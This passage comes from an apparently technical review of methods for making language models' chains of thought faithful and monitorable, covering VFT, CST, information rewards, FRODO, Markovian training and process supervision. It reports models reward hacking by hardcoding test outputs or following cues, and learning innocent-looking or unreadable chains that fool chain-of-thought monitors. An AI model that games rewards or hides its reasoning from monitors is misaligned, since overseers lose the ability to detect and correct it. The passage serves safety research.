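They collected Llama 3.1 8B's responses to questions with and without two kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer but the chain didn't mention the cue, Claude 4 Sonnet made small edits to the chain written without the cue, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended with the cued answer. They started from the uncued chain because a cue often distorts the model's reasoning. When the cue didn't change the answer, they used the uncued chain unedited, as in bias-augmented consistency training (BCT).

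They then ran reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward as in their BCT test, which favoured a cued wrong answer on 90% of the questions. The reward depended only on answers, never on the chains. The main measure is the share of all responses that follow the cue without acknowledging it:

$$\text{undetected hacks} = (1 - \text{acknowledgment rate}) \times \text{rate of following the cue}$$

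The results below are for the five cues that the fine-tuning had not covered.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Acknowledgment rate, before → after | Undetected hacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| BCT | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| VFT | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, so VFT did not prevent the cheating, but it kept the undetected share at 6%. In a rerun on three cues left out of both stages of training, the rate of undetected hacks was 15% with VFT and 63% with no preparation. These two models had about the same accuracy on ordinary questions after reinforcement learning (63% and 65%).

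The rise from 43% to 94% is surprising because the reward did not favour acknowledging the hint. A likely explanation is that chains mentioning the hint usually end with the hinted answer, which earns the reward, so training reinforces the mention along with the answer. This only works if the model already writes such chains fairly often. The untrained model mentioned the hint only 8% of the time, so most of the rewarded chains left it out, and reinforcement learning mainly strengthened those.

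These figures come from a judge that knew which cue to look for, so a monitor looking for an unknown hack would probably miss more. The cues are also simple enough for the model to follow without reasoning. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, where the model has to plan a hack in writing, training it to discuss hacks could lead it to find ones it would otherwise have missed.

Hase and Potts compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b and reported a G-mean gain of 27 points for CST and 5 for VFT. CST had both higher recall and fewer false positives. But the score comes from a simulator, and CST trains against a simulator, while VFT uses a judge that looks for acknowledgments. The comparison also appears to cover only VFT's supervised stage, and in Turpin's experiment more than half of the rise in acknowledgment came after that stage. The results suggest that CST's chains are more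 informative to a simulator than those of a model trained with only VFT's supervised stage, but they don't show which method would leave fewer undetected hacks after a flawed reward has taught the model to cheat.

### Rewarding information about the answer

Both methods need someone to think of an influence and build prompts that test for it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that requires neither step. It is based on the conditional mutual information $I(A; C \mid P)$, which measures how much the chain $C$ reveals about the answer $A$ beyond what the prompt $P$ already reveals.

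Suppose a monitor reads the prompt and the chain, but not the finished code, and has to decide whether the code is hardcoded. Call that property $Y$. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from reading the chain as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; C \mid P)}$$

so a chain that carries no information about hardcoding can't help. They also split the total information into two parts:

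$$I(A; C \mid P) = I(Y; C \mid P) + I(A; C \mid P, Y)$$

The total information that the chain reveals about the code includes what it reveals about hardcoding and everything else, such as the names of the variables. A monitor can't work if the total is zero, but the total can be high even when the chain contains nothing about hardcoding. Rewarding the total therefore helps only if some of the added information is useful to the monitor.

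To compute the reward, they sample 16 chains $c_k$ for a prompt, each with its own answer. For attempt $i$, they estimate

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(a_i \mid c_i, p) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(a_i \mid c_k, p)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.15, and the estimate is $\log(0.9/0.15) \approx 1.8$. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after every chain, the estimate is zero, because no chain distinguishes it. The team divides the estimate by the length of the answer, scales it and caps it before adding it to the other rewards.

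### Training against a monitor

Anwar and colleagues tested this reward under conditions that encourage concealment. In a Python task much like the coding agent's, Qwen2.5-7B earned a reward for passing two visible tests, while a hidden third test revealed hardcoding. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. In a third, the model translated statements into Lean and earned a reward if the code compiled, even if the theorem was trivial. A monitor read each chain, and the model earned an extra reward when the monitor judged it honest.

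With the monitor's reward, the Python model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to write innocent-looking chains and went back to hardcoding. In the other two tasks, misleading chains appeared even without the monitor's reward, and adding it made them worse. When the team also added the information reward, the Python model stopped hardcoding, and the mathematics model never started giving false negative answers. In the Lean task, hacking fell but didn't stop.

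A repeat of the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B gives the clearest figures. Each cell compares the start of training with the end.

| Reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacking rate | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 73% → 17% | 6% → 83% | 16% → 10% |
| Compiles + monitor | 68% → 2% | 6% → 98% | 16% → 1% |
| Compiles + monitor + information | 65% → 51% | 5% → 18% | 10% → 15% |

The information reward prevented most of the damage here, but by the end about half of the monitor's verdicts were wrong. The claim that a model can train against a monitor without its reasoning degenerating is well supported for the Python and mathematics tasks, but only partly supported for Lean.

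Anwar and colleagues also had a language model score how completely the chains explained the answers, on a scale from 0 to 4. The information reward raised the score from 1.7 to 2.6 in the Python task. In the mathematics task, however, the model that had learned to fool the monitor and the model trained with the information reward both produced chains that scored 3.3, so a chain can look complete and still hide how the model chose its answer.

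The reward needs careful tuning. When the reward could grow too large, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple chains of thought followed by code that often didn't work at all, because this made the code easy to predict. The right scaling also varied widely between models.

The information reward would not push the model to mention the professor, because a chain that argues for Mars on the grounds that Mars is small and light predicts the answer very well and can earn the full reward without mentioning her. The theory covers only properties that can be determined from the prompt and the output, such as whether code is hardcoded. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory also applies to properties of the computation behind the output.

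### Rewarding disclosure and rewarding appearance

CST and the information reward both put training pressure on the reasoning text, but they reward disclosure by comparing the text with a fact about the model's behaviour, so hiding misbehaviour lowers the reward. When a reward depends only on whether the text looks innocent, a model can raise it by hiding misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn of this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where penalising visible misbehaviour in a chain can teach a model to hide it.

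Anwar and colleagues also tested a reward that illustrates this difference numerically. It gives +1 if the monitor's verdict matches the hidden test result and −1 if it doesn't. In the Python task, passing the visible tests earns 1, and the monitor's reward is +1 for a verdict of honest and −1 for a verdict of hacking. For code that passes the visible tests, these rewards add up to the totals below. The last column shows a combination they did not report.

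| | Tests + monitor | Tests + monitor + truth | Tests + truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution, judged honest | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hardcoded, judged honest | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hardcoded, judged hacking | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With only the monitor's reward, a hidden hack earns as much as a real solution, and an open hack earns nothing. Adding the truth reward makes the real solution the best choice, which fits the low hacking rates the team observed under the combined reward. But an open hack still earns no more than a hidden one, because the monitor's penalty cancels the truth reward. Without that penalty, the rewards clearly favor open hacks over hidden ones but don't discourage hardcoding.

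As in the last column, CST rewards an accurate report and neither rewards nor penalises the decision to follow the professor. It checks the report against the model's own answer to the other prompt, so it doesn't need a hidden test or an answer key. VFT avoids the problem differently, because the reward in the reinforcement learning that follows depends only on the answers. If the developer later penalised the admissions that VFT produced, the model would again be rewarded for hiding hacks, so Turpin and colleagues advise against doing this. They suggest using admissions to find and repair flaws in the reward before training again, or to discard bad answers when the model is in use.

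Rewarding a model for disclosing a cue's influence can also teach it to follow the cue. In CST, a chain gets the extra weight for helping the simulator only when the simulator is wrong without it, which usually means that the cue swayed the model. Training on these examples therefore reinforces the cued answer along with the admission. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 could make cues more influential, so developers should track how often cues change answers as well as how often the model admits their influence.

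### Where these rewards can still be gamed

A weak simulator may reward particular phrases in the reasoning instead of the information it conveys. By default, the simulators in CST predict without reasoning first. Hase and Potts name only one simulator for each experiment, so some of the gain may be specific to that simulator. Most simulators worked well with rewriting but gave very weak results with reinforcement learning alone, which became competitive only when the simulator was allowed to reason first. Before trusting the score, a developer should therefore check that a person or a different model can make the same predictions.

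The information reward has a stranger weakness, because its reader is the model being trained. A private code that only this model understands would earn as much as plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested for this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations such as $32u + 4 = 3044$ while making a monitor expect the wrong answer. They ran the training five times with the information reward:

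- In one run, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote out nearly every step.
- In three runs, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored when it gave its answer.
- In one run, it wrote chains that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had the highest information score of all, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

Current models may be too weak to use a private code well. Scoring the chains with the monitor's probabilities instead would remove the incentive, but the team did not try this.

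A model could also raise the information score by copying its answer into the chain. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a stronger model would do this by training gpt-oss-120b on science questions and telling it in the prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge found a clear intention to exploit the grader in only about 1% of chains, and the team concludes that gaming was rare. The increase in copying suggests that a model's reasoning can shift towards what the grader measures without the model stating such an intention.

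Admissions can also become routine. Before reinforcement learning, models trained with VFT often named both the cued answer and the one they would otherwise have given. Afterwards they mostly wrote something like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which reveals the cue but not the alternative. They also began to write an admission almost every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct admission and correct silence, peaked at 77% during training and then fell to 57% (chance is 50%). The cue almost always determined the answer in this setup, so the admissions were nearly always true. A model that carried the habit into ordinary use would make many false admissions, and the true ones would be hard to pick out. CST's low false positive rate on SNLI is good evidence that comparing each admission with the model's behaviour prevents these false admissions.

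Influences that nobody tested are the hardest to address. Hase and Potts ran a version of CST in which the cue appeared only in the other prompt, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and when it picked the wrong one, its explanation didn't help the simulator. They suggest this may be why the gains on varied counterfactuals were so small. They also trained separately on cues and on varied counterfactuals, and improvement on one did not carry over to the other. A developer who wants the coding agent to disclose that the visible tests shaped its code would therefore need to train on pairs of prompts with and without those tests, and do the same for every other influence that matters.

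## Training the answer to depend on the written reasoning

Rewards for disclosure work only for influences that someone has thought to test. Another group of methods changes how the model gets from the chain of thought to the answer, without changing the chain's wording. A model that has finished its chain can still attend to the prompt, so a professor's opinion in the prompt can affect the answer either through the chain or directly. If training could prevent the direct effect, every influence on the answer would have to pass through the chain, including influences nobody had anticipated.

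### One model to write the chain and another to follow it

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train answers to depend on the written reasoning in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They gave models reasoning chains that argued for a different answer and found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time. Their remedy, FRODO, uses one small model, the inference module, to write a chain and another, the reasoning module, to read the question and the chain and give the answer.

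For each training question, GPT-3 supplied a correct chain and some bad ones, which were either irrelevant or led to a different answer. The inference module learned from these through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. This half of FRODO does judge the text. The reasoning module's training is what makes the answer depend on the chain. Let $x$ be the question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ the correct chain and answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ a counterfactual chain and the wrong answer it supports. The module minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

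$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(y^+ \mid x, r^+), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y^- \mid x, r^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - [\,h(x, r^+, y^+) - h(x, r^-, y^+)\,]\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is ordinary training on correct examples. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}$ teaches the module to answer Mars when the chain argues for Mars, even though the right answer is Jupiter. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ pushes the module's score $h$ for the right answer to be at least 1 higher after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one. (The published formula has a plus sign before the bracket, which would train the module in the opposite direction and is presumably a misprint.)

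FRODO, with 770-million-parameter modules, scored 4.7 to 5.7 points higher on four question-answering datasets than models fine-tuned only on correct chains. Paul and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell when a counterfactual chain replaced a good one. For a 3-billion-parameter version on StrategyQA, it fell by 39.9 points with FRODO and 32.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. FRODO's drop was 34.6 points without the counterfactual loss, which therefore accounts for much of the difference. On a second dataset, FRODO increased the drop by only 2 points.

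A larger drop means the module follows bad reasoning more often. When GPT-4 ignored altered steps in arithmetic problems, it was often because it recognised the errors and carried on correctly. FRODO trains the reasoning module not to correct errors this way, trading that ability for a closer link between the chain and the answer.

FRODO's gains may not carry over to newer models. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reran it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, replacing the chain with dots changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before FRODO training and 48.0% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 47.0% to 7.4%. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, models trained with FRODO had almost the same average on a combined faithfulness score as untrained models (0.365 and 0.366). Wang and colleagues were comparing FRODO with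 their own method, so an independent team should repeat the test.

The problem persists in much larger models. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric or a record of a program's variables at each step, from which the answer follows by a fixed rule. They then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-235B gave a program output that matched its own record 74% of the time, but matched an edited record only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at code can compute the output directly from the program. Stronger instructions helped little, but the team reports that preference training on edited structures helped substantially.

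### Predicting the answer without the question

FRODO's reasoning module receives the question as well as the chain, so it can still ignore the chain. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a chain from the question, and the same model then predicts the answer from the chain alone. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the chain. This resembles a solver pipeline, except that the model replaces the solver and the chain is in ordinary language.

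If $a$ is the correct answer and $c$ is the chain, the reward is

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c')$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original and $c'$ is the frozen copy's own chain for the question. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 after the new chain and 0.2 after the old one, the reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The second term is the same for every chain in a batch, so it cancels when the team standardises the rewards. No grader reads the chain. The wording affects the reward only by making the correct answer easier or harder to predict.

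The model uses the same weights to write its chain of thought and to read it, so each update trains both skills. Penalizing drift from the original model's way of writing discourages the model from developing a code that only it could read.

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and compared the method with a version that can see the question when it answers:

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
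|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of MMLU. In the addition task, before training, Llama listed the numbers in its chain of thought and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time, so a reader could check each sum.

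When the team corrupted the chains, the hidden-question model lost more accuracy than the other version on every task except addition. The difference was 25 points on ARC-Challenge and 5 on GSM8K. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because a model that can reread the question can still use it when the chain is damaged. On addition, where both versions needed the steps, they lost about the same amount of accuracy.

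The test with other models is more informative. As training went on, Llama's GSM8K chains also helped Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2 predict the answers better. GPT-2 is far too weak to decode an elaborate private code, so much of the useful information was probably in plain language.

Viteri and colleagues don't claim full faithfulness. They acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a chain that merely supports it, but they think this is unlikely on problems too hard to solve that quickly. Their argument doesn't cover cues, because the model can copy the professor's answer without solving the problem. If professors in the training data were usually right, the model could earn the reward by writing a short argument for whatever the professor said without mentioning her, and its answer would still depend entirely on the chain.

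### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues apply a similar idea to the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Once the model's attempts have been scored, the training software runs them through the model a second time to work out how each weight should change. Jia and colleagues intervene only in this second pass, and their method doesn't need a simulator, a judge or a monitor.

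The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to prompt tokens during this second pass. It sets the attention score $z_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ wherever $i$ is an answer token and $j$ is a prompt token, so the prompt gets zero weight and the model has to predict the answer from the chain. The drawback is that this differs from how the model wrote the answer, when it could attend to the prompt.

The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch. Answer tokens can attend to the prompt as usual, but no gradient flows back through those attention links. If the model earns a reward by reading the professor's guess straight from the prompt, the update doesn't directly strengthen that behavior.

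*CoT Gradient* restricts which positions in the text can change the weights. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be 1 at chain positions and 0 elsewhere, and let $\text{sg}$ mark a quantity that the update treats as fixed. Each linear layer with input $\mathbf{X}$ and weights $\mathbf{W}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{Y} = (\mathbf{X} \odot \mathbf{m})\mathbf{W} + \big(\mathbf{X} \odot (1-\mathbf{m})\big)\,\text{sg}(\mathbf{W}) + \mathbf{b}$$

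The output value is unchanged, but only the first term can change $\mathbf{W}$. The learning signal from the answer still reaches the chain, and it can change how the model processes the chain, but not how it processes the prompt or the answer.

*FACT* (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the prompt less reliable. It finds the small change to the prompt's internal representation that would increase the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ most,

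$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$$

adds it to the prompt and computes the update under that disturbance. A model that relies on fine details of the prompt does badly under this treatment, which gives it a reason to rely on the chain.

The methods' computational requirements differ enough to determine which ones a developer can use. In the table, $s$ is the length of the whole text in tokens, $p$ the length of the prompt, $d$ the width of the model, $n_h$ the number of attention heads, $L$ the number of layers, and $\ell$ the layer at which FACT disturbs the prompt.

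| Method | What it blocks or disturbs | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Attention from answer to prompt | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ |
| Gradient mask | Learning signal through that attention | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ |
| CoT Gradient | Weight changes from positions outside the chain | $O(s d^2 L)$ | $O(s d L)$ |
| FACT | The prompt's internal representation | $O((L-\ell)\, s d^2)$ | $O(p d)$ |

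The two masks don't work with FlashAttention, a standard technique that avoids storing every attention score, so the memory they need grows with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues allowed texts of up to about 2,800 tokens in their code experiment and about 11,000 in their harder mathematics experiment. At the longer limit, the masks need roughly 15 times as much memory per text, and the team found both infeasible. Modern reasoning models often write chains of more than 11,000 tokens, so only CoT Gradient and FACT look practical for them.

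### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

In the first experiment, the team trained Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt said that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number, and the guess was right 75% of the time. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, so it could score about 75% by copying the professor.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the professor's wrong guesses, but its chains seldom contained the guessed number. All four interventions made the number appear much more often. CoT Gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy than the other methods when the professor was wrong, so it reduced the model's reliance on the guesses as well as exposing it.

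The team then changed the guessed number in either the prompt or the chain and measured which change affected the answer more. After ordinary training, the number in the prompt mattered more, but after training with either mask or CoT Gradient, the number in the chain mattered at least about as much. FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently.

This second test is stronger evidence, because the first counts any chain that contains the professor's number as mentioning the hint. Suppose she guesses 400 for 17 × 24, which is 408. A chain that says "17 × 24 = 400" counts, although a reader would see only a multiplication mistake. When the guess is right, a chain that works out the answer without relying on the guess also counts.

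### Code repair, where hacking continued in the open

The second experiment resembles the coding agent's situation. Gemma3-4B received a buggy program with a set of visible tests and earned a reward for code that passed them. The model could either repair the program or hardcode the expected outputs in a lookup table.

None of the interventions stopped the hacking. With every method, the model came to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became more common. Under ordinary training, the chains almost never revealed the lookup table. They revealed it much more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, and CoT Gradient was the most stable of the three. As judged by a language model, disclosure among the hacked solutions was close to complete with CoT Gradient. The pattern was the same with Gemma3-12B.

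The gradient mask failed at both sizes, producing chains about as silent as those from ordinary training. The mask only stops the update from directly strengthening the link between prompt and answer, so a model that already reads the tests from the prompt can keep doing so. This may explain the failure, but the mask did help on arithmetic, and Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Their rule-based measure counts a hack as disclosed if the lookup code appears in the chain. In the one example they publish, the chains from all three successful methods mention bugs or unhandled inputs, introduce "a corrected version" and then give the lookup table. The model drafted its hack in the chain and copied it into the answer. A monitor that reads the chain can catch this, but the chain misdescribes the code's purpose. The table is also obvious in the final code, so the chain adds little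 for a monitor that can read both. It would add more if the monitor had to act before the model gave its answer, or if the hack were harder to recognise in the code.

### Hints that were absent from training

In the third experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of competition-style problems, without hints. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient. Accuracy was about the same for both. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 problems that the model had not trained on.

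The two models followed the wrong hints about equally often throughout training. But among answers that followed a hint, ordinary training made the chains less and less likely to reveal the hint, explicitly or implicitly. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgment stayed stable, and the implicit rate levelled off at around 0.9.

This is the best evidence that the method generalises, because nothing in training involved hints. If "implicit" means the same as in the arithmetic experiment, the figure of 0.9 is the share of chains that contain the hinted value. When an answer follows the hint, that value is the answer, so about nine in ten of these chains would contain their own final answer. That is useful evidence that the answer comes from the chain, and the decline under ordinary training is a real loss. But it doesn't mean that nine in ten chains mention the hint. The explicit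 rate is closer to what matters for monitoring, and on that measure CoT Gradient helped by preventing a decline.

### Routes that a mask leaves open

The prompt can still influence the answer even when answer tokens are blocked from attending to it. The model attends to the prompt while computing its internal representation of each chain token, so that representation can hold information that the written word does not. An answer token that attends to the word "therefore" could pick up the professor's guess from that word's representation.

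Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which uses such a mask whenever the model answers a question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found the effect in models that answer questions about images. After the researchers cut the direct link between answer and question, the question's content still reached the answer through punctuation and other tokens in between. Markovian training closes this route because the model has to read the chain afresh without the prompt. Jia and colleagues' masks leave it open, although the team has some evidence that the chain's text carries the answer. Training with their interventions made the answer easier for an outside model to predict from the text alone.

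A mask that hides the question can also raise faithfulness scores almost automatically, because a model that then loses its chain has little information left to answer from, so its answer is bound to change more often. Wang and colleagues combine a mask with fine-tuning on three kinds of altered example, including chains that argue for a different answer and questions with a misleading cue. On easy science questions, replacing the chain with dots changed 4.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers. This rose to 7.8% with fine-tuning alone, 61.0% with the mask alone and 63.6% with both. As with solver pipelines, most of this score comes from the set-up rather than from what the model learned.

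Some of the prompt usually has to stay visible while the model writes its answer. Wang and colleagues hide the question but not the answer options, because the model needs them to match its conclusion to a letter. A cue among the options, such as a comment marking one as correct, could still influence the answer directly. The problem is harder for a coding agent, whose answer has to use exact names from files in its prompt. If it couldn't see those files when writing code, it would first have to copy everything it needed into its chain of thought.

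### Dependence on text that says something else

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would guarantee only that the answer depends on the chain. In the multiplication example, the answer 400 follows from the written product, but the chain omits the reason for the error.

Making the answer depend on the written reasoning also does not ensure that the reasoning stays in ordinary language. One of Anwar and colleagues' training runs produced unreadable chains. Viteri and colleagues guard against this with a penalty for drift. Jia and colleagues used no such penalty in the arithmetic and code experiments and only a very small one on DAPO-Math. Their chains seem to have stayed readable, but longer training might make them less so.

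Jia and colleagues used only models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and they name larger models, long agentic tasks and subtler shortcuts as open questions. Somov and colleagues' results with program traces suggest that larger models can solve more problems without written steps, so training would have to suppress a stronger tendency to answer directly. Larger models might also be better at writing a chain of thought that supports an answer they have already chosen.

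Jia and colleagues point out that their interventions alter the update while methods such as Counterfactual Simulation Training alter the reward, so a developer could use both. The reward would favour chains that disclose the professor's influence, and the changed update would encourage the model to base its answers on those chains. Jia and colleagues did not test the combination.

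## Rewarding correct reasoning steps

A model whose answer depends on its written reasoning can still reason badly. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so a solution earns full credit only if every step is sound. Its supporters expected it to make AI systems safer as well as more accurate.

### The case for supervising the process

Writing for Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the safety argument for process-based systems in 2022. In an outcome-based system, the developer adjusts the whole system until its results score well. In a process-based system, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the work on each part. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, rather than because similar telescopes had succeeded.

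They give two reasons to prefer supervising the process. The first is that many important tasks don't produce results soon enough to learn from. A forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects can't be scored for decades, but a reviewer can check now whether the forecaster found the relevant studies and weighed them sensibly. The second is that any measure of results is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. It may eventually become easier for a capable system to corrupt the measure than to do the work, but corrupting it brings no reward if the developer never rewards results.

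Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind make a similar point in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the nudge.

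OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) said that rewarding each step encourages a model to follow "a human-approved process", which should make its reasoning easier to interpret. It also claimed a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning that the safer method performed better than the alternative. That would remove a common reason developers avoid safer methods.

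Ought, however, argues for systems made of parts with understood roles and little hidden computation, which is closer to factored decomposition than to one long chain of thought. Grading written steps is not enough to meet this standard, because it does not limit the computation inside the network.

### From step labels to a solution score

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. Developers build and use one as follows:

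1. A generator, the model that solves the problems, writes solutions with one step per line.
2. People label the steps. Uesato's annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before it count as correct and the rest as incorrect.
3. The PRM learns to predict the label at the end of each step. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r_i$ is the PRM's estimated probability that the step is correct, training minimises

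$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

4. The developer combines the step scores into one score for the solution, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

In step 3, a wrong step adds 2.3 to the loss if the PRM gives it a 0.9 probability of being correct, but only 0.1 if that probability is 0.1.

The triangle problem from earlier, with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, shows how the scores combine. The probabilities here are invented.

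| | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Find the hypotenuse first | 0.98 | Find the hypotenuse first | 0.98 |
| Step 2 | √(5² + 12²) = 13 | 0.95 | √(5² + 12²) = 16 | 0.10 |
| Step 3 | 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | 0.97 | 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | 0.60 |
| Product | | 0.90 | | 0.06 |
| Minimum | | 0.95 | | 0.10 |

A program that checks only the final answer gives both solutions full marks. The PRM scores A much higher than B, and its scores also show where the mistake in B is.

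Multiplying the scores penalises longer solutions. A ten-step solution that scores 0.97 on every step has a product of 0.74, so it ranks below A even though its weakest step scores higher than A's. The choice made little difference in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

A developer can use the finished score to choose the best of many sampled solutions, which leaves the generator unchanged, or as a reward to train the generator. Much of the early evidence comes from choosing among samples, while the safety argument is mostly about training.

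### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the steps of solutions whose final answers were right.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
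| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for process supervision here. The two models got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained on final answers reached many more of them through flawed reasoning. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks a character uses in two days if he uses 6 a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

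An outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether a solution's final answer is right, reduced flawed steps about as much as the process reward model did. Its predictions for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics. Bad steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, but manipulating a user may be a good way to get a high satisfaction rating.

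The last four rows differ too little to rank the methods. People checked 200 problems per model, and the 3.4% figure would be 0% if both raters had to agree on an error and 6.8% if one rater's judgment were enough.

Lightman and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using models based on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly gave labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

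For each of 500 test problems, the generator produced 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models were trained on different data, the team also ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds on the same solutions, with labels from the large PRM instead of humans. Process supervision gave better results at every data size. The team thinks Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because they had too few step labels to show the advantage.

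Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so the 78% and the claimed negative alignment tax both measure how well a PRM selects from a fixed model's solutions. OpenAI said in its announcement that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse, but the experiment didn't test this.

A generator that never receives the PRM's scores can't learn to exploit its scoring errors, but selection can still find wrong solutions that happen to score well. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's did not, although it gave high scores to some solutions with counting errors.

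Developers have since achieved much higher scores on these problems without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for its final answer and format, solved 95.9% of the same 500 problems without a reward model to choose among its attempts. It was a different model with far more reinforcement learning, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of supervision. But it means that high accuracy in mathematics no longer depends on grading the steps.

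### Labels without human labellers

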